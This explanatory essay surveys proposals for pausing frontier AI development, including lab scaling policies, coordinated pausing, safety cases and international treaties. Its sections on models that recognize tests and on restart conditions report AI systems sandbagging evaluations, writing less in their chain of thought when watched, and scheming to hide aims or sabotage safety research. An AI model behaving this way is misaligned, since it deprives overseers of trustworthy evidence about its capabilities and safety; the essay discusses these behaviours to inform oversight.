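A model crosses one of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The safeguards for this threshold include classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under the plain rule, a lab whose model could give this help but whose classifiers were easy to trick would have to stop until it had better ones.

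Starting or ending a pause requires someone to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. A safety case is one way to organize that judgment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. In the weapons example, the objective might be that the model doesn't make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely. The argument would be that the classifiers keep people from getting help with an attack, and the evidence would be the results of many attempts to trick the classifiers. The scope would cover the model as the lab sells it, but not a stolen copy running without classifiers.

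A lab can argue that a weak model is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability. Once a model crosses the threshold, the lab has to show instead that people can't access the capability and that the model won't misuse it on its own initiative, which is far harder.

### Anthropic's promise and its revisions

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

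Anthropic had difficulty following the policy even while its models were fairly weak. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal. The 2023 policy also mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer, meant to leave a margin between a passed test and real danger. Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Without a reliable margin, a lab may learn that a model is dangerous only after building it.

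By February 2026 the tests had also become less conclusive. Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the thresholds for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, without the unconditional promise.

Anthropic reasoned that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful lab paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

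It still promises to delay in two situations:

- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- *Its competitors are careful.* If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make an argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

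Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, although Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it used that freedom in November when it delayed pretraining by six weeks. But a company can pause without a policy. A commitment is useful because it binds the company when it would rather continue. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has a section of commitments related to competitors.

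The argument about careless rivals is serious, and a later section discusses it. But it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic also acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the unconditional commitment before a rival had made it hard to keep. The most obvious change since 2023 was that models had come much closer to the thresholds.

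OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. It requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, which could make known routes to severe harm easier, and during development for models at the "Critical" level, which could open up entirely new routes. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI added in 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

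Anthropic's promise lapses when the company stops believing that it has a significant lead, which outsiders can't observe directly. OpenAI's exception applies only if a rival releases something, which everyone can see, but one reckless company could give OpenAI grounds to lower its standards.

Competitive pressure is also likely to grow as models approach the thresholds. Rodriguez points out that a lab pausing for a month today falls about a month behind, but the same pause might put it several months behind if a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research. Both companies would then have the strongest reason to use their exceptions when the safeguards mattered most.

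### Binding the rivals too

If careless rivals are the problem, one remedy is a rule that binds them too. Alaga and Schuett proposed such a rule in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), eleven days after Anthropic published its first policy. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and the other developers get a warning. Those with similar models pause too. They all resume once they have analyzed the danger, taken adequate precautions and reached certain safety thresholds.

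During the pause, developers would stop training and releasing the dangerous model and any similar ones, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and stop publishing related research. Participants would have to stop releasing frontier models with downloadable weights, because nobody can restrict access to a model that anyone can download. While the pause lasted, the dangerous model's developer would isolate it, guard it against theft, find out why it failed, and try to make it safer.

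"Similar" is hard to define. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing features such as architecture, size, training data and computing power, but don't specify how to measure similarity. If one lab's model turns out to be able to design a pathogen, rivals have to decide whether their own models resemble it, and many of the facts they need are trade secrets. A cautious lab would probably pause, while a bolder one would look for a difference that justified continuing. An auditor who works with several labs could make the comparison without revealing their secrets to each other.

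The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in what makes a developer comply.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A lab that keeps its test results secret escapes most of the pressure |
| Collective agreement | The developers have promised one another to pause under set conditions | Antitrust law may forbid the promise |
| Shared auditor | The developers have agreed to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | A developer can refuse to sign up |
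| Legal requirement | The law orders tests and a pause | The law stops at the border |

Antitrust has become a more pressing problem now that labs are discussing a joint slowdown. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), warned that such a deal could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output, which would raise significant issues under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Alaga and Schuett thought that going through a third party might avoid some of these concerns. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It might serve as that third party and could maintain common thresholds, but it would need further powers to order a pause.

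The treaty outlined in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* would give governments the decision to pause. A developer could continue after the computing power that goes into a model passes a set threshold, but official AI safety institutes would supervise the work and test the model at intervals during development. The developer would also have to undergo audits of its security and management. If the institutes concluded that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty countries would have to make sure that its development paused.

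The institutes could also demand safety cases showing that risk is below a stated number, as nuclear regulators do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000. Engineers have methods for estimating that chance, but nobody has a comparable method for frontier models yet, so the institutes would at first have to rely on judgment.

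Member states remain responsible for enforcement, so a government might have to stop its own leading lab because an international network told it to. The Existential Risk Observatory says the United States and China would both have to join, and proposes checking compliance through chip tracking, remote monitoring of data centers and inspections. One commenter doubted that the dominant countries would give up their advantage, citing slow progress on carbon emissions. Governments might still find this treaty easier to accept than MIRI's draft agreement because it doesn't begin with a halt, but it depends much more on the institutes recognizing danger in time.

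A threshold can also trigger something milder than a pause. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US to prepare thresholds that mark when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past them, companies would have incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that even this would do more good than harm. But a false alarm does less harm when the response is mild, so a government could set the threshold lower and act earlier.

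### Who sets the threshold

Under the labs' own policies, each company sets the thresholds it has to obey. Rodriguez objects to this, and to the fact that each company evaluates its own models and can change its thresholds at any time.

Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its rules. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and operate autonomously would trigger further tests, rather than automatically trigger stronger safeguards. In the same revision it added a threshold for AI research, and in March 2025 it added another for helping state weapons programs. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

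Some of the looser rules may have been honest corrections. Anthropic said the level of autonomy it first had in mind would not have justified the stronger safeguards, and a first guess from 2023 was likely to need revising. But when the company that sets a threshold also benefits from moving it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a correction or an excuse.

A model crosses the current threshold for AI research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic later specified that this means doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is close to the threshold. This doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed it, because METR used a different baseline and gave a wide range. But the estimate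 suggests that the answer could depend on the baseline, which Anthropic chooses.

Version 3.0 leaves the final decision about risk to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. If their case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the decision. Outside experts must review some of the reports and can publish their disagreements, but they can't order a pause.

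### Models that recognize tests

An independent judge would solve the conflict of interest, but would still need tests that work. According to Rodriguez, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that somebody was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less there. Researchers have also caught models deliberately doing badly on tests after the models worked out that a high score would prevent their release.

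These behaviors can defeat the rule in two ways. If a model hides a dangerous capability, the pause never begins. If a model behaves well only under observation, the pause may end too early, because good behavior is part of the evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.

Tests still have some value, because a model can't demonstrate a capability it lacks. If it finds an unknown security flaw in software that billions of people use, as Astra did, it has that capability whether or not it recognized the test. A test can therefore give convincing evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. It gives much weaker evidence that a model hasn't, which is the result a lab needs in order to continue, because the model may have deliberately underperformed.

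Training may not fix the problem either. Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, argued in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalizing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of models that can automate research consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence for those systems' safety.

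### What would justify a restart

The restart condition is the vaguest part of these rules. Alaga and Schuett don't specify their safety thresholds. Anthropic asks for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and says it can't yet give much detail about which tests or safeguards will be necessary. This vagueness leaves room for methods not yet invented, but it also means that honest people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the pause is over.

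A strict condition would be extremely hard to meet. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* considers the risk of scheming, in which an AI hides its aims and works against its developers. Even on very optimistic assumptions, getting existential risk down to 0.25% would take further evidence that is 13 times as likely to appear if the AI is safe as if it is not. These figures imply a starting risk of a little over 3%. Someone might reasonably think there is an 80% chance that scheming won't be a problem and still have no good way to find out whether it will be. Earlier AI systems could help with the research, but the lab would need to know that they hadn't sabotaged it.

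### The case against waiting for a threshold

The AI Futures Project thinks judgments about whether models are safe should not currently set the pace of development. Westover (2026) makes the argument most fully in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He describes a rule that requires a company to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company must halt development until it deals with their concerns.

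Part of Westover's argument would hold even if the auditors never made a mistake. He imagines a magic box that can tell whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm. Blocking only the deployments that the box identified as dangerous would still be a bad way to pace AI, he argues, for several reasons:

- *Theft.* A company with poor security can lose its methods to someone who uses them to build a dangerous model, even if the company never builds one itself.
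- *Late braking.* A driver who knows exactly where the cliff edge is should still brake early, because the brakes may work less well than expected.
- *Credibility.* Rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. A company that slows down now pays a price, which shows that it is serious. A sudden pause near the end may also leave too little time to negotiate an international agreement.
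- *Secrecy.* Companies would have a reason to avoid releasing models, or giving them tasks on which they might misbehave, so people would know less about what AI can do.

Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make unprincipled judgments under strong pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval." Because the cases would be complicated and there is no agreed standard, regulators could also more easily favor one company over another. He is also worried, though less so, that the pause rule could hold companies back for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

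Objections that assume perfect auditors are strongest against a rule that covers only deployment. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would also stop training and the publication of research, and would have developers guard dangerous models against theft. OpenAI has described how to make a safety case for training a new model, which could keep a dangerous model from being trained. Mowshowitz isn't sure this would be enough, but thinks a full version would be far better than current practice.

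The problem of slowing down too late is harder to avoid, because all of these versions wait until somebody finds or predicts a dangerous capability. Christiano also thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later.

Westover would begin with limits that don't require judging whether a particular model is safe. He suggests a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a cap on research compute at 10% of its end-of-2026 level, or even zero. Companies would use the time to improve security and work on alignment, and researchers would develop a science of risk assessment. Meanwhile, governments would try to negotiate an international ban on AI lasting until people know how to build it safely. If that failed, Westover would have the US sabotage China's AI development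 to gain more time for safety work.

Thresholds can be useful despite these problems. Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. A fixed speed limit could set the normal pace of development, and a threshold could trigger a pause in an emergency. The threshold would sometimes fail, but less would depend on it than if it were the only safeguard.

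### Whether the conditional pause displaced a moratorium

Some critics objected to these policies on political grounds from the beginning. In a 2023 post, the campaigners Connor Leahy and Gabe, who gave only his first name, claimed that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress toward artificial general intelligence should stop, but supported RSPs much more vocally. As a result, the two said, people often told them that they were in a minority and that there was evidently an acceptable way to continue. They also said Amodei had used the RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had proposed a version of the policy, called it a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

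Leahy and Gabe called this concealment lying, and several commenters objected. One pointed out that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because $15 is more likely to pass. Another asked whether most of the accused even believed that all progress should stop. The wage example answers the accusation of dishonesty well, but it doesn't settle whether the smaller demand made the larger one harder to win.

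The practical defense of the conditional pause is that labs would not have accepted any other kind, because a company that expects the danger to be years away can promise to stop later without changing anything today. *We're not ready* accepts that training even slightly bigger models adds to the risk, but warns that a campaign for an immediate pause might produce only a partial one. Some countries might pause, and researchers might move to others. A government might also ban large training runs but allow better algorithms and more hardware. Developers could then resume scaling with a method that the ban didn't cover, or with safety measures that looked good but were inadequate.

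The evidence that RSPs kept a moratorium off the agenda is thin. It is mostly what people told two campaigners for a moratorium, and a moratorium would have faced plenty of opposition anyway. But the practical defense has lost much of its force. Anthropic accepted an unconditional commitment while the thresholds were distant, then withdrew it two weeks after writing that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached one. A lab's willingness to promise a pause while the thresholds are distant is weak evidence that it will keep the promise. The policies had a more lasting effect on legislation. GovAI says they served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, which the companies can't rewrite on their own.

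## Halting under an international agreement

MIRI asks governments to stop frontier development before any model has proved catastrophically dangerous, because a conditional pause works only if somebody recognizes the danger in time. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the agreement's limits should be conservative because nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities. They concede that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet and describe their numbers as best guesses.

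### What the draft would stop

The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before the model is trained. They measure hardware in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Limit | Level | What it would mean in practice |
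|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | No new general-purpose model with even a tenth of GPT-4's estimated training computation |
| Ceiling on further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Developers could adjust today's models but not rebuild them into much stronger ones |
| Monitored band | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A run needs approval in advance and may use only listed methods |
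| No oversight | Below 10²² FLOP | Students, hobbyists and small firms could train without asking anyone |
| Largest unmonitored cluster | 16 H100s | About $500,000 of hardware in 2025; anything larger goes into a declared facility |

The ceiling is lower than the computation used to train some models that were near the state of the art in August 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, had used about three times as much to train its V3 model. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds that about 30 models had passed ten times the ceiling by 2025, starting with GPT-4. MIRI's rule is far stricter than the 2023 pause letter, which would have let labs keep training models up to GPT-4's level.

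Existing models could stay in use. OpenAI could keep selling the version of ChatGPT it had when the agreement took effect, but couldn't train a successor. The separate limit on further training matters because many developers have published their models' weights, and no government can recall those copies.

A university that wanted to train a model in the monitored band would first have to estimate the computation it needed and show its code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the data center, would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying capabilities. It could also grant exceptions, even above the ceiling, for work such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety tests.

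### Tracking the chips

A country could evade these limits by training in secret, so each member would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s and make sure it is in a facility that inspectors can visit. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them and then use them remotely, much as companies already use computing power rented from cloud providers.

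The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the ceiling, so a private cluster can run small experiments but is too slow to be a good way to break the main rule. A data center with 100,000 H100s would pass the ceiling in under three hours, so enforcing the rule there depends entirely on inspectors knowing what the chips are doing.

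Large clusters are easy to find because they use a lot of electricity. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate clusters down to about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Their appendix allows up to two years for finding the smallest covered clusters, which conflicts with the 120 days in the agreement itself. They also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and a government that wanted to cheat could spread some of them over many small sites.

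New chips are easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to make them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data center. The United States and China could also cap yearly production so that no country stockpiled enough chips for a sudden race.

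### Restricting research

Computation limits weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run at the limit could match one that uses a hundred times as much computation today. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

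The draft would therefore restrict research into making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, training it across scattered sites, and improving AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, could continue.

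To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, protect whistleblowers, and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. With so few people to monitor, oversight of large projects looks feasible, but a handful of people developing a new method on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

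The restrictions on research are the most intrusive and least finished part of the draft agreement. It leaves the technical body to decide which research to ban, so a machine-learning professor could not tell from the text which lectures would be illegal. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment somebody creates it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A ban on publishing better training methods would raise the same question in a much larger field.

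### Who checks, enforces and changes the rules

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. It appoints the head of the technical body, who in an emergency can immediately change the training limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. Either government can also veto a permanent change. Other members may recommend amendments but cannot vote on them.

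Inspectors could check what the chips in declared data centers were doing by using cameras, measuring power and rerunning declared work. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training with current methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

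Under the draft agreement, a member that suspects a hidden data center can request a challenge inspection. If the Council approves the request by consensus, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. China and the United States could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory, or a finding that they had broken the agreement. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own verification efforts with their own intelligence services.

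Enforcement begins with sanctions, visa bans, and appeals to the UN Security Council. If those fail or there is no time for them, any member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize the chips, or attack the facility. It must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has ended, and the other members promise not to retaliate. These measures also apply to countries outside the agreement. A member can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

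These rules might work as written against a small country. But the United States or China seems very unlikely to accept an attack on its data centers without retaliating, whatever it had promised. Between those two, the agreement depends on each being able to detect and punish the other's cheating. The inspections reduce the danger of a mistaken accusation, but they don't remove the underlying threat of attack.

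### Building an off switch before using it

Governments could build much of the machinery for a halt without agreeing to one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier paper from the same MIRI team, calls the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development an "off switch". The switch would include chip registers, trained inspectors and tested ways of checking data centers. These could exist for years while labs continued to train larger models, and a halt would begin only if governments decided to use them.

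The distinction makes wider alliances possible, because someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary today may still want governments to be able to order one after an accident. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper says it seems uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. The general idea probably is uncontroversial, but building a working switch wouldn't be, because governments would have to reveal where their chips are and let rivals inspect them. Amodei has asked that the US government be able to halt development temporarily, which would supply a legal part of the switch in one country.

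The paper compares an off switch and halt with three other futures:

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop, then stop | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | Washington races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies continue with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
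| Threat of sabotage | Countries slow one another by threatening to wreck advanced projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with a harmful regime or set of values. The ratings are MIRI's judgments, not calculations, and they make the halt look slightly better than it should because they assume countries have already managed to cooperate. The paper lists the difficulty of reaching that cooperation separately. It also calls the halt "not a complete strategy", since somebody must still work out how to build AI safely afterwards.

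### Plan A keeps some development going

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a different deal in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

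Under Plan A, countries would declare their computing infrastructure and then pause all new training runs while they negotiate, according to a reader's account by hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*. Training would later resume under joint rules. Plan A uses the pause to set up a regime for building more slowly, whereas MIRI's draft would keep its ceiling in place until the risks of superintelligence had been dealt with, possibly for decades.

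The plans also take opposite positions on publishing research. MIRI would forbid researchers to publish better training methods. Plan A would require developers to publish what happens in their frontier training data centers, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project). Data centers that only serve customers would remain private. Openness should help safety researchers and reduce the advantage of secret projects, but it would also give the best available methods to any country that left the deal.

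Plan A is meant to prevent that through a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China's data centers would be in Canada and similarly exposed. If one side broke the deal, the other could disable the violator's chips. MIRI's draft mentions mutual kill switches and data centers in third countries as possible additions, but doesn't require them.

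Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed data centers could make the situation less stable. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack partly because they would survive it. A valuable data center that an enemy can switch off instead gives its owner a reason to act first in a crisis, and a false alarm could lead to its destruction. This is a serious problem for Plan A, though disabling chips would kill far fewer people than a nuclear exchange.

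The "dry tinder" in Forethought's title is the computing power that builds up during a slowdown. If the deal collapses, a country could use all of it at once, and AI might then improve much faster than it would have without any deal. Forethought thinks the size of this risk depends on how bad things would be without a deal. Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving on the present course loses little if an eventual intelligence explosion is faster, but someone who puts extinction at 10% and expects no rapid explosion by default could lose a great deal. MIRI's draft also lets chips exist, so it has the same problem, but in a milder form because its research ban would leave a defector with weaker methods.

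*AI 2040* also considers other courses, which Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*: sabotaging China's projects to gain time (Plan B), spending America's lead on safety (Plan C), continuing to race (Plan D), and shutting everything down (Plan S). Plan S is closest to MIRI's proposal. The AI Futures Project sympathizes with Plan S but doesn't recommend it, because governments would be hard to persuade and the shutdown would probably break down over time.

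MIRI's Nate Soares, by contrast, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and then continue. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. The disagreement is partly about whether AIs somewhat stronger than today's can do useful alignment research while people still control them. If they can, a total halt wastes time that Plan A would use well. But if an AI able to solve the hard problems is already too dangerous to trust, seeking its help under Plan A brings the danger closer.

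### What would permit a restart

Scher and colleagues suggest demanding conditions for lifting their limits:

- an alignment field that has solved problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious development project under global monitoring

The report suggests that world leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, but the legal text has no article on restarting. The agreement has unlimited duration, but labs could resume frontier training whenever the United States and China agreed to raise the ceiling, even if alignment researchers objected.

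Plan A requires much less before ordinary frontier training can resume after its opening pause. Governments need a working system of transparency and monitoring, but they don't need to have solved alignment. The harder decision comes at the end of the scenario, in 2040, when people hand control of further progress to AI systems. Developers make safety cases along the way, and Plan A also considers what happens if officials approve flawed ones.

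The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Its scientific condition resembles MIRI's, but it names nobody to decide when scientists agree. The public condition is a larger difference, because a system that every expert considered safe would stay banned if people didn't want it, while MIRI's draft would let two governments restart without asking the public. The statement also has no equivalent of MIRI's ceiling, so someone could sign it and still accept much larger models in the meantime.

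### What "waiting for a treaty" can mean

People who say they are waiting for a treaty may disagree about what labs should do in the meantime. Some want a lab to keep building until an agreement binds its rivals. Others want a government to stop its own labs first and use the pause to bring other countries into negotiations. MIRI's draft agreement doesn't settle this, because it assigns duties to countries and doesn't cover what a lab should do before its country joins.

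In its summary of the 2025 paper, MIRI suggests that the United States could begin with a domestic pause, as leverage for a global one, if it were confident that other countries' AI didn't yet pose a threat. But MIRI considers an international pause safer and more politically viable. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That is long enough to open negotiations but probably not to finish them. Catching up might take longer if Chinese labs lost access to the American models they learn from.

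Plan A's opening pause suggests a compromise in which both governments stop new training runs together and negotiate the permanent rules afterwards. They would still need a deal, but a much smaller one than MIRI's, because they would not have to define dangerous research or agree on a restart. Inspectors would only have to confirm that data centers were running existing models.

MIRI's draft implies that a halt becomes harder to enforce with each model labs train before an agreement. The draft concentrates on stopping training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Once they can, Scher and colleagues write, governments must also control how people use finished models, which takes more invasive monitoring. METR's review of Anthropic suggests that models may have reached that point. If they have, the draft's rules are already too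 weak by its own reasoning.

### Whether governments could verify it

Verification looks more technically feasible than many opponents assume. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that countries could verify rules for AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install simple monitoring hardware in the data centers and build a separate one, trusted by both sides, to check sensitive computations without revealing them. But that timeline is much longer than the 120 days in MIRI's draft. Until better tools exist, MIRI would rely on inspectors who stay on site, or on switching chips off.

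Verification also raises fears of a surveillance state. In response, Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, points out in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the plan's chip rules mostly require factories, large buyers and data centers to register and accept inspections. He compares this to how governments have long regulated foods such as eggs or milk. The comparison works well for chips, since hardly anyone owns 16 H100s, but not for MIRI's research rules, which would have officials interview scientists and watch where they work. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. Even so, the research rules would need strong legal protections.

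### Whether China would join

Opponents of either plan can object that China or America would never agree. Mowshowitz replies to both objections with "Not with that attitude", which is a fair rebuke to people who refuse to try but isn't evidence about what the Chinese government would do.

Under MIRI's draft, China would gain an equal seat on the Council and a veto over every change, and the United States would give up its lead, a drawback that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A country that is behind has less to lose from a freeze if it believes the leader has really stopped.

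It is less obvious what China would give up. The draft restricts research into making better AI chips, so China would have to stop trying to catch up in an industry where it depends on foreign technology. Members could sell one another chipmaking equipment only with US consent. If the agreement later collapsed, the United States would still have far more computing power. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for guaranteed access to chips or limits on the American chip stock, but the draft includes neither. Both governments would have reason to join mainly if they came to fear superintelligence more than each other.

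### Whether anyone would ratify it

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the AI security advisory company Gladstone AI, think a treaty will not be ratified. They may well be right, since ratification in the United States takes two-thirds of the Senate. But a president can make some international agreements without that vote, as Barack Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2015. The next president can leave such an agreement just as easily, and Donald Trump left the Iran deal in 2018. Congress would probably also have to pass a law before the government could stop private companies from training models.

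MIRI replies that governments often lack the will for a policy and then suddenly find it, perhaps because of a near miss or a surge of public support. This is true of some policies, but the same reply could be used to defend any proposal, and it doesn't help predict when the change will come. The draft's staged path is a better answer. The two countries would begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then disclose information about their main systems and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Each step would be useful even if the next never came, and together they would build much of the off switch.

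### Whether the halt has an exit

Critics who prefer a controlled slowdown say MIRI's draft has no exit plan. They also fear that its research ban would delay the exit, because alignment researchers would have to work with old or weak models, although the draft does let the technical body allow some safety tests above the ceiling. In the last two stages of the path, the world solves the problems that prevent safe superintelligence and then builds it, but the path doesn't explain how to get there. MIRI can reasonably answer that people who have studied alignment for another decade will write a better plan, but the agreement could still specify who will judge the evidence.

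Plan A has a similar gap, though its story is much fuller. A LessWrong critique, also titled *AI 2040*, calls it only half a deal because the plan explains in detail how governments would see and disable each other's chips but includes no procedures for making decisions. MIRI's draft includes such procedures, but its two vetoes could easily cause deadlock.

The vetoes are also a reason to fear that a halt would never end. If American labs seemed likely to benefit first from a restart, China could refuse to raise the ceiling even after researchers had solved alignment, and the world would lose much of what advanced AI could do for medicine and prosperity. Existing models and narrow AI would make up for only part of that loss.

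History gives more reason to expect an early collapse than a halt that lasts too long. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. Companies and armies would press to end an AI halt for as long as it lasted. Yet anything that made the agreement harder to leave would also make it harder to end for good reasons. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a restart test before they signed. An independent scientific panel would apply the test, and both governments would have to agree to overrule a favorable finding.

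## Stopping without waiting for competitors

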